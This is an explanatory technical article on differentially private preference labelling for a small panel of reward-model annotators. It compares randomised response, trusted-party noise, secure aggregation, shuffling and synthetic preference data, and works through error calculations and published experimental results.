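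An older study suggests that relying on a small panel can hurt a model's performance on new people. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, found that language models could recognise the most productive annotators in three datasets and often did worse on examples from annotators they hadn't seen. Annotators wrote the text in those datasets, which gave the models more clues about who they were than a choice between two machine-written answers would. The paper's advice to test on people who gave no training labels still applies to a panel.

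Groups of annotators also differ from each other. In *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners in 9.2% of the 2,885 comparisons where each group was unanimous. Both groups still ranked the six AI models in the same order, because many of the differences cancelled out in the averages. A reward model trains on the individual comparisons, so it may not benefit from this averaging, although Jha didn't test one. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found that existing reward models poorly match the opinions of several demographic groups.

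### Splitting the error into parts

Suppose the developer wants to estimate how often people prefer an answer that cites a source. Across the population this happens with probability π, but each annotator has their own long-run share. Let ρ be the fraction of a single label's variance that comes from these differences between people. The variance of the panel's estimate is then

ρπ(1 − π)/K + (1 − ρ)π(1 − π)/N + [e^ε/(e^ε − 1)²]/N

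Annotators' shares vary around π with variance ρπ(1 − π). Averaging over K independent people divides that variance by K, but collecting more labels from the same people does not reduce it. An annotator with a fixed share still chooses differently from one comparison to the next, which accounts for the rest of the ordinary variance. The privacy flips add the same noise to each label as they did in the poll. The variation within each annotator's choices and the privacy noise both average out over all N = K × m labels.

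For the running example, take an even split, ε = 1 and ρ = 5%. Annotators' own shares then have a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. The three parts of the variance are:

| Source of error | Variance | Shrinks with |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between people | 0.000347 | K |
| Ordinary variation in each person's choices | 0.000007 | N |
| Privacy flips | 0.000026 | N |

The flips raise the standard error by only 4%, from 1.88 points to 1.95. They make the label noise about five times as large, but label noise is a small part of the total. Adding three annotators would offset the increase.

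The small panel adds much more error than the privacy noise does. Even without privacy, its 36,000 labels estimate this share only as precisely as one label from each of about 700 people. Doubling everyone's workload would reduce the private standard error from 1.95 points to 1.91, while spreading the original 36,000 labels over 72 people would reduce it to 1.43.

### Is 5% realistic?

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, note that nobody has directly measured this kind of correlation among annotators who label data for reward models. A small fiction study, *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), gives a rough idea. Seven students compared 60 pairs of AI-written stories, each with one story from a reasoning model and one from a model without that training. One student chose the reasoning model 37% of the time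 and another 80%. The paper's variance estimates imply a ρ of roughly 4% to 11%, depending on which models the students compared. At 11%, the panel's standard error would be 2.78 points without flips and 2.82 with them.

Sadab and Sakhawat's raters differed more. Removing one of the three changed the top-ranked system in two cases out of three. Some of the variation came from how generously each person used the rating scale, and having them choose between two answers would remove that part, but the raters also disagreed about which systems were better. Sadab and Sakhawat calculated that three people could not produce a reliable ranking by the usual standard however many sentences they rated, but that 27 people could with the existing 290 sentences. By that standard, a panel of 36 is not obviously too small. Other tasks need more people. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through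 Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), accounting for raters' consistent habits raised the best number of raters for one dataset from 40 to 100.

The formula also assumes that the annotators are a random sample of the people whose preferences matter. If all 36 come from one profession or one contractor, they may share a bias that recruiting more people from the same source won't correct. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that stressful working conditions could also shift many annotators' judgements in the same direction, though they offer this as a hypothesis to test.

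### When do the flips matter again?

The flips had little effect in the example because each person gave 1,000 labels on the same question. With fewer labels each, they matter much more. The table gives the standard error in percentage points for 36 people, an even split and ρ = 5%:

| Labels per person | No privacy | ε = 1 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 | 18.0 | 34.0 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 6.0 | 10.9 |
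| 100 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 1.88 | 1.95 | 2.15 |

At ε = 1, the flips and the differences between people contribute equally to the error when each person gives about 74 labels. Expert panels often collect fewer labels per person. Ten experts with 25 labels each, as in *Eeyore*, would have a standard error of 4.7 points without privacy and 7.7 points at ε = 1.

A reward model with many weights has the same problem even when everyone gives 1,000 labels. In the large-sample approximation, fitting d weights multiplies the label noise by d but leaves the error from differences between people unchanged, so the first column of the table can be read as labels per person per weight. With 100 weights, each person gives 10 labels per weight, and the row for 10 labels shows that the flips raise the typical error from 3.2 points to 6.0. With five weights, they raise it only from about 1.9 to 2.3.

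Some preferences also show up on only a few prompts. If just 20 of each person's 1,000 comparisons bear on religion, the standard error for that question rises from 2.6 points to 4.4. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found wide differences in the values people wanted answers to reflect. But when language models wrote four answers to an everyday prompt in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets contained an answer reflecting traditional values. Asking a model to write four answers with diverse values raised that to 60%. A panel that labels ordinary pairs may therefore appear to agree because the answers differ little on the values that divide its members.

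### What flipping does to agreement rates

Developers often check annotators by measuring how often they agree. When both labels are randomised, the margin by which agreement exceeds 50% is multiplied by (p − q)². At ε = 1, two annotators who truly agree 73% of the time appear to agree only 55% of the time. The earlier correction for agreement rates recovers the true figure but makes sampling error 4.7 times as large.

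Rules that act on individual disagreements fail when labels are randomised. *HelpSteer3-Preference* discarded samples on which annotators disagreed strongly. In *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark of computer-use tasks, three annotators judged each attempt and senior reviewers settled disagreements. A similar rule applied to preference labels randomised at ε = 1 would be triggered 59% of the time even when all three annotators agreed. *OSReward* also asked annotators to write down their reasoning, which would reveal the choice that the randomisation is meant to hide.

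### Can the developer still spot careless annotators?

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) model careless annotators as choosing at random on some fraction of comparisons. They argue that comparing annotators with experts works poorly for preferences, because careful people can legitimately disagree, and propose checking whether each annotator's own choices are consistent. A developer can also check annotators with comparisons that have an obvious answer.

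The table shows how many comparisons each check needs to distinguish a careful annotator from one who always chooses at random, with a 5% chance of misjudging either. The true rates for careful annotators are illustrative. A random chooser scores 50% on every check.

| Check | Careful annotator, true rate | Recorded rate at ε = 1 | Comparisons needed, no privacy | Comparisons needed, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
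| Agrees with a careful colleague | 73% | 55% | 46 | 1,100 |
| Gives the same answer when asked again | 80% | 56% | 24 | 650 |
| Picks the obvious answer | 90% | 68% | 11 | 74 |

Obvious comparisons work best because they check a randomised answer against a known one, so the signal shrinks by a factor of p − q rather than (p − q)². *Users as Annotators* (2025) uses a similar signal, since attentive users should choose a stronger model's answers over a weaker model's more often than inattentive users do. Self-consistency checks also use twice the privacy budget because they ask the same question twice. The software could leave answers to obvious comparisons unflipped, but something would then have to stop the developer from labelling a sensitive question "obvious".

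Careless annotators usually still take care over some of their labels. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that inconsistency varies by degree and that annotators' demographic and psychological traits don't predict it, so screening people by background can't replace testing them on obvious comparisons. At ε = 1, with 74 such comparisons, the developer could estimate the fraction of labels an annotator takes care over with a standard error of about 30 percentage points. With a 5% chance of wrongly flagging each careful person, the developer would flag about two careful people in a panel of 36.

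Algorithms that estimate annotators' quality and the right answers together have similar difficulties. They give more weight to people who match the consensus, recompute the consensus and repeat. Sun, Dong and colleagues (2018) warn in *Truth Inference on Sparse Crowdsourcing Data with Local Differential Privacy* that noise in the answers can grow as the steps repeat. They also show that randomised response can give large errors when each worker completes few of the tasks. Their version of local differential privacy also hides which tasks a worker completed, and a panel with assigned comparisons may not need that protection.

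Losing these checks may be tolerable. If three of the 36 annotators chose at random, the panel would lose about 16% of its effective labels on close comparisons, and the developer could collect more to compensate. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), leaving out workers with lower agreement rates did not help. Anthropic chose its regular crowdworkers mainly by the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, which label flips would not affect.

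Malicious annotators are harder to deal with, because they can bypass the software and send whatever labels they like. Correcting for random flips then amplifies their influence, so at ε = 1 each label they send shifts an estimate 2.2 times as far as an honest annotator's label does on average. Someone who recorded A on all 1,000 comparisons would be easy to catch, since the software would report A only about 73% of the time even for an annotator who always preferred it. But if they cheated on only 20 chosen comparisons and answered the rest normally, the cheating would be almost impossible to detect from the labels.

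### Can each annotator have their own reward model?

If annotators differ, a developer may want to model each one separately. *TIGER* (Gu, Lin et al., 2026) did this for two PhD students, who each rated 2,000 research ideas. The first student's model ordered 76.6% of that student's held-out pairs correctly, and the second student's model ordered 74.7% of them correctly. On the second student's held-out pairs, the second student's model scored 80.0% and the first student's model scored 74.6%.

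Randomised labels would make gains of two to five points hard to achieve. At ε = 1, one annotator's 1,000 labels are worth about 214 true ones, even if every comparison is close. A personal model with five weights trained on them would have a typical error of about 8 points, and one with 100 weights would have an error of 34 points, which would make it useless. Many datasets have even fewer labels per person. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) used a median of 225 pairs per person from one dataset and 15 from another. At ε = 1, these would be worth about 48 and 3 true labels.

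A shared model with one or two personal adjustments is more realistic. From 1,000 of one annotator's labels at ε = 1, the developer can estimate how often that person favours cited answers. The standard error is 3.4 points, which is small compared with the 11-point spread between people in the example. This works only because the guarantee is per label, since a per-annotator guarantee would prevent the developer from learning a person's general tendencies.

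The developer also has to know which labels came from the same person to fit personal adjustments and check individual annotators. Jha found that some preference datasets omit this information. Without it, an annotator's traits are harder to infer, but the developer can't tell whether a result depends on two or three unusual people.

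## What can a small panel use instead of randomising every label?

Randomising every label suits annotators who trust nobody else with their true choices. If they are willing to trust another party or a protocol, the developer can train a more accurate model on the same labels, or offer a privacy guarantee that covers each person. The developer can also reduce how much the model has to learn from the panel's labels.

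| Option | Whom the annotators must trust | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| Private training on true labels | The party that holds the labels and trains the model | One label or one person |
| Secure aggregation | Enough fellow annotators not to collude with the developer | One label or one person |
| Shuffling randomised labels | A go-between that does not collude with the developer | One label |
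| Adding a few weights to a public model | Nobody, if the labels are randomised | One label |
| Synthetic preference data | The party that generates the data | One comparison, including its prompt and answers |

### One trusted party

Suppose the panel trusts one organisation to hold the true labels, and the developer wants to know how often people choose answers that cite a source. The organisation calculates that share for each of the 36 people, averages the shares and adds noise once. Replacing everything one person contributed moves the average by at most 1/36, so Laplace noise with a standard deviation of 3.9 points gives a per-annotator guarantee at ε = 1. One randomised label from each person gave an error of 18 points under the same guarantee.

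Several weights are harder to protect. When comparisons are close, fitting a linear reward model requires only one quantity that depends on the labels:

S = sum over all comparisons of (y − ½) × x

Here y is 1 if the annotator chose A and 0 otherwise, and x is the difference between the two answers' features. The prompts and answers are not secret, so the organisation can add noise to S and solve for the weights. Under a per-label guarantee, the noise has to hide a change of one x in S. Under a per-annotator guarantee, it has to hide the effect of changing 1,000 labels at once. In a model with five features, that can move S about 400 times as far.

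The table gives the approximate error, in percentage points, for the panel's 36,000 labels, assuming Gaussian noise, evenly spread features and δ = 0.00001. It leaves out the error from differences between people.

| Weights | No privacy | Flipped labels, per label, ε = 1 | Trusted party, per label, ε = 1 | Trusted party, per annotator, ε = 1 | Trusted party, per annotator, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
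| 5 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.6 | About 20 | About 4 |
| 100 | 2.6 | 5.7 | 2.8 | Over 100 | About 20 |
| 1,000 | 8.3 | 18.0 | 13.3 | Over 100 | Over 50 |

With a trusted party and a per-label guarantee, models with up to 100 weights perform almost as well as they would without privacy. If the guarantee is per annotator instead, the panel can fit only about five weights at ε = 8 and fewer at ε = 1.

### Adding noise at every training step

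A neural reward model needs many training steps, and the trainer has to add noise at each one. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests a method called user-wise DP-SGD. At each step, the trainer draws a batch of users and averages the gradients from some of each user's records. If a user's average is longer than a limit C, the trainer shortens it to C. The trainer then averages across users and adds noise proportional to C. Since no user can contribute more than C, the noise hides all of a user's records together.

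The researchers fine-tuned a small GPT-2 model on text, not preferences. They used Enron emails, counting each sender as a user, and book summaries, counting each book as a user. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts held-out text better. On emails from about 18,000 senders, raising ε from 0.5 to 8 lowered perplexity from 35.1 to 28.3, compared with 18.6 without privacy. The summaries are the closer test for a small panel because they covered only about 180 books. There, the same increase in ε lowered perplexity only from 27.4 to 27.0, about an eighth of the way to the 24.1 reached without privacy.

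Zhang and colleagues designed AUP-RLHF to need less noise when people agree. It trains the reward model on true labels, so annotators have to trust the trainer, and its guarantee covers all of one person's labels. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of annotators and average each person's gradient over their labels.
2. Count how many pairs of these averages lie within a distance τ of each other. Add noise to the resulting score, and stop training if it is too low.
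3. Remove outliers. Keep anyone whose average is within 2τ of at least two thirds of the batch, drop anyone for whom that share is below half, and decide at random in between.
4. Average the remaining gradients, add noise proportional to τ, and update the model.

The noise depends on τ because, once the outliers are removed, no single person can move the average far. In theory τ can shrink as 1/√m, because averaging more labels makes each person's gradient more precise. The error bound then falls as each person gives more labels, whereas it rises when a privacy budget is split across randomised labels.

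That theory assumes everyone's labels come from the same distribution. In the earlier example with ρ = 5%, the differences between annotators would make τ about seven times as large as sampling error alone requires.

### How well did AUP-RLHF work?

Zhang and colleagues ran two tests with far more people than a small panel. The first had 2,500 users give 10 labels each to train a model to write positive film reviews. The second had 1,800 users give 50 labels each for summarisation. In both, they made the reward model by updating only the last layer of a small public language model, then used it to tune Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B.

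On film reviews, AUP-RLHF achieved higher rewards than randomised response, user-wise DP-SGD and a third private method when the tuned models had moved equally far from the original. On summarisation, GPT-4 compared each tuned model's summaries with those from the model before preference tuning. At ε = 3, every private method won fewer than half of its comparisons, so tuning produced no visible benefit. With Gemma-2-2B, AUP-RLHF's win rate rose from 39% at ε = 3 to 63% at ε = 8. The improvement is large, but ε = 8 is a weak privacy guarantee, and the experiment used 50 times as many people as the panel of 36.

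The researchers also report how much noise each method added on the summarisation data:

| Labels per user | AUP-RLHF, ε = 1 | AUP-RLHF, ε = 3 | AUP-RLHF, ε = 8 | User-wise DP-SGD, ε = 1 | User-wise DP-SGD, ε = 3 | User-wise DP-SGD, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.366 | 0.139 | 0.086 | 1.101 | 0.726 | 0.531 |
| 10 | 0.586 | 0.175 | 0.102 | 1.284 | 0.809 | 0.578 |
| 20 | 1.051 | 0.246 | 0.128 | 1.631 | 0.928 | 0.639 |
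| 50 | 2.429 | 0.461 | 0.189 | 2.402 | 1.182 | 0.750 |

Noise rises with the number of labels per user because the total number of labels is fixed, so more labels per user means fewer users. With ten times as many labels each, people's averages are more precise and τ can fall by a factor of √10. But each batch then has a tenth as many people to hide one person's contribution, which multiplies the noise by 10. Together, these changes multiply the noise by √10, or about 3.2. In practice, going from 5 to 50 labels per user multiplied it by 2.2 at ε = 8, 3.3 at ε = 3 and 6.6 at ε = 1. At ε = 1 and 50 labels per user, AUP-RLHF no longer had any advantage over the simpler method.

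With the total number of labels fixed, the square-root rule implies 4.5 times as much noise at 1,000 labels per person as at 50.

Chua and colleagues' results also cast doubt on whether real users often agree closely enough. They found that, in most settings, the noise-reduction technique AUP-RLHF later adopted beat ordinary clipping only if τ was less than a tenth of C. On their emails and book summaries, τ was about as large as C. The users in Zhang and colleagues' tests may have been more alike. Those users had equal, round numbers of labels, which suggests that the researchers divided existing datasets into artificial users, and a random division would remove most differences between them.

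A batch of 36 can also fail the agreement test by chance. If all 36 people agree, the score is 36 and the threshold is 28.8, but the noise specified in the algorithm would stop training at the first step about 24% of the time at ε = 1, 4% at ε = 3 and 0.05% at ε = 8. Every further step adds another chance of stopping.

The accuracy theorem for AUP-RLHF does not cover a panel this small either. The method divides people into groups and uses each group for one stage of training. For 1,000 weights, 1,000 labels per person and ε = 1, the theorem requires roughly 650 people in the smallest group and more than 5,000 in total. The method might work with fewer, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

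### What is the smallest possible panel?

AUP-RLHF averages gradients at every step, so it matters how few people a private average needs. Esfandiari, Mirrokni and Narayanan (2021), in *Tight and Robust Private Mean Estimation with Few Users*, studied this for a trusted party and a per-person guarantee. They proved that no method can find even the rough location of the average when the number of people is at most

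(1/3) × (1/ε) × log(1/δ)

With δ = 0.00001, the minimum is 3.8 people at ε = 1 and 38 at ε = 0.1, so a panel of 36 is large enough to meet it at ε = 1 but not at ε = 0.1. The paper also gives a method that works with C × (1/ε) × log(1/δ) people, where C is an unspecified constant. At ε = 1 that is 11.5 × C, so 36 people are enough only if C is about 3 or less.

The number of people this method needs doesn't grow with the number of weights. It averages each person's data into one point, draws a ball around each point, and picks a location at random, strongly favouring places where many balls overlap. If the points are too scattered, it usually returns no answer. A version of the method still works when up to 49% of people send malicious data, which would break an ordinary average.

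The estimate is accurate only if each person has enough data. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the error is of order

√d/(εK√m) + 1/√(Km)

times the spread of a single data point. For the panel at ε = 1 with 1,000 weights, the first term is 0.028, which looks promising. But the omitted logarithms multiply it by more than 200, so the theorem promises nothing useful at this size.

The proof still holds if one person's data points are correlated, as long as the correlation is at most about 1/m, where m is the number of labels per person. At ρ = 5%, that allows up to 20 labels per person. Beyond that, differences between people limit how tightly their averages cluster, and the proof no longer guarantees the same improvement from more labels. *Private Mean Estimation with Person-Level Differential Privacy* (2024) relaxes another assumption by allowing data values with no fixed maximum size, but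 it also assumes that everyone's samples come from one distribution.

### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation lets the developer learn a noisy total without anyone seeing the individual contributions. In a common design, each pair of annotators' devices agrees on a random mask, which one device adds to its contribution and the other subtracts. Each masked contribution looks like random numbers, but the masks cancel in the total.

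The sum S is well suited to this because each annotator's software can compute its own part of S, add a little noise, mask the result and send it. The developer gets the same noisy sum that a trusted party would have released, so the accuracy matches the trusted-party columns of the table. For 100 weights with a per-label guarantee at ε = 1, the error would be 2.8 points, compared with 5.7 for flipped labels.

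The devices have to supply the noise together. If each adds 1/36 of the required variance, the total is large enough only when all 36 people cooperate. To allow for six people who drop out or reveal their noise to the developer, each device must add 1/30 instead. If everyone cooperates, the standard deviation of the total noise is only about 10% larger than necessary.

Training a neural network this way is more demanding. Every device needs the current model, or at least the features it produces, and has to take part in each step. Each step also uses some of the privacy budget. Someone could send an enormous gradient behind the mask, so the system would need to check each gradient's size without seeing its contents. Without stored labels, the developer also needs another private total each time they try a different set of features, test accuracy or check an annotator's care.

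None of the experiments on private preference labels described here used secure aggregation. The calculation for S suggests that this method would be worth testing on a linear reward model.

### Why shuffling does little for a small panel

Shuffling keeps the randomised labels but removes the names. *Augmented Shuffle Differential Privacy Protocols for Large-Domain Categorical and Key-Value Data* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which each person's software randomises a report and encrypts it so that only the collector can read it. A shuffler then puts the encrypted reports in random order and passes them to the collector. The collector can read the reports but can't tell who sent them, provided the shuffler doesn't collude with it.

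Feldman, McMillan and Talwar (2020), in *Hiding Among the Clones*, explain why this strengthens privacy. Every report is partly random, so some people's reports look exactly as if they came from the person an observer is interested in. The number of these "clones" varies by chance, which masks that person's effect on the total. The resulting ε shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of people, so large groups benefit most.

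A later version of the bound, given in *Fully Oblivious Differential Privacy for Frequency Estimation in the Augmented Shuffle Model with Trusted Processors* (2026), promises an improvement only when

ε before shuffling ≤ ln[n/(8 ln(2/δ)) − 1]

With δ = 0.00001, no positive ε satisfies this condition for fewer than 196 people. At ε = 1, the condition requires 363 people, and shuffling then reduces ε only to 0.67.

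The bound is somewhat loose for a yes-or-no label. Suppose all 36 people label the same comparison at ε = 1, and the 35 people other than the one whose privacy is being measured prefer the same answer. An exact calculation then gives ε ≈ 0.79 after shuffling. This improvement is small, and it requires a failure probability δ that randomised response alone doesn't need.

Shuffling can hide a label only among other labels on the same comparison, because the developer needs to know which comparison each label belongs to in order to train on it. The bound would reduce ε from 1 to 0.09 if all 36,000 labels counted as one crowd, but they don't. If every annotator gets different comparisons, each comparison has only one label and shuffling hides nothing. A developer who assigned the comparisons can also use the public prompts to look up who gave each label.

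Giving everyone the same 1,000 comparisons avoids this, but the model then trains on fewer distinct pairs. Shuffling the labels separately for each comparison would also unlink each person's answers, so an observer couldn't combine hundreds of them to infer a trait. This helps in practice, but the developer could no longer detect careless annotators. It also doesn't provide a strong per-annotator guarantee, because each person still contributes to 1,000 shuffled sets and the privacy losses add up.

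### Asking less of the panel

The error depends on how many weights the labels have to determine, so a developer can compensate for a small panel by learning fewer of them. One way is to start from a public reward model and learn only a correction:

new score = public score + w₁ × feature₁ + … + w_d × feature_d

A public reward model can already distinguish competent answers from poor ones, and using it uses up none of the panel's privacy budget. The panel's labels can then correct that model on a few chosen features, such as length, politeness or whether an answer cites a source. With five corrections and a per-label guarantee at ε = 1, the panel's flipped labels give an error of about 1.3 points. The corrections can only represent preferences that the chosen features capture.

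*Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) provides the closest experimental evidence that a small trainable part can be enough. Cho and Sun froze Gemma-2B-IT, a public two-billion-parameter language model, and trained only a linear layer on top of it, adding noise to the gradients. Their guarantee covers one complete record (the prompt, both answers and the label) because users' prompts may contain personal details. It requires a trusted trainer and does not cover everything one annotator contributed.

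Cho and Sun trained on 32,000 comparisons from Anthropic-HH, close to the panel's 36,000. Reward accuracy on held-out comparisons was 58.9% at ε = 0.5, 59.4% at ε = 1 and 59.7% at ε = 2. Since accuracy barely changed as ε quadrupled, the frozen features probably limited it more than the noise did. Two methods that added noise while tuning the chatbot scored 52% to 53%. That comparison is not entirely fair, because they scored those chatbots by the total probability each one gave an answer, which tends to penalise long answers.

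Their simulations test the same idea using the same measure for every method. With 1,000 comparisons, seven features, ε = 1 and a strong penalty for departing from the original model, the private reward model left 43% of the possible improvement unrealised. The figures for the two methods that tuned the policy privately were 106% and 480%, meaning both did worse than no tuning. With only 100 comparisons and a weak penalty, however, private DPO did better than the private reward model, because a weak penalty lets errors in the reward model affect the policy more.

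Cho and Sun also used their private reward model to select among answers from the unchanged public model. In one example, a user asked for a company founder's phone number. With two or four candidate answers, the reward model selected one containing an invented number. With eight or more, it selected a refusal, which matched the human preference.

### Generating synthetic preferences

A developer who wants to train several chatbots may prefer a private dataset to a private model. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (Gao and Yang, 2026) presents DPPrefSyn, a method for producing such a dataset. It first represents each comparison as the numerical difference between the preferred and rejected answers. Private methods then reduce each difference to 20 numbers and sort the comparisons into five clusters, and the trainer fits a private linear reward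 model for each cluster.

To create new data, DPPrefSyn has a language model write five answers to a public prompt. It then picks a cluster at random, with probability proportional to its size, and uses that cluster's reward model to choose the best and worst answers. These two answers become a synthetic comparison unless their scores are too close. The clusters represent kinds of preference, not individual annotators, and the privacy guarantee covers one original comparison.

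On Anthropic-HH at ε = 2, a chatbot tuned on the synthetic data beat the dataset's preferred answers in 56.5% of comparisons. A chatbot tuned on the real data won 37.0% with privacy and 38.7% without it. Synthetic data can beat the original because a stronger language model wrote its answers. Fine-tuning on the selected answers alone reached 55.2%, so most of the gain came before DPO.

Gao and Yang report that DPPrefSyn kept its advantage when both methods used the same prompts or the same answer generator. But the win rate still depended heavily on the generator. When they tuned Qwen-3-4B in a test on the OpenAssistant dataset at ε = 4, synthetic data written by another Qwen model gave a win rate of 86.5%, compared with 54.9% for private training on the real data. When Llama-3-8B wrote the answers, synthetic data gave only 51.7%. A high win rate is therefore weak evidence that the data preserved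 annotators' particular opinions.

The OpenAssistant dataset has 14,167 preference records, fewer than half of the panel's total, so the method does not need a very large collection. The method has no per-annotator privacy guarantee, though, and one person's 1,000 records could together have a large effect on the clusters and reward models. Jiang and colleagues also leave protection for whole users to future work.

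A panel that trusts nobody with its true labels can still train a reward model with only 20 weights. Reversing a label changes the sign of the difference between two answers but not the directions along which answers vary, so the developer can find the 20 main directions from the public prompts and answers without using any privacy budget. Fitting the 20 weights to the panel's 36,000 randomised labels at ε = 1 would give an error of about 2.6 points, compared with 1.2 without privacy. The main directions may not be the ones people care about, so the developer should check the model's accuracy on held-out labels before relying on it.
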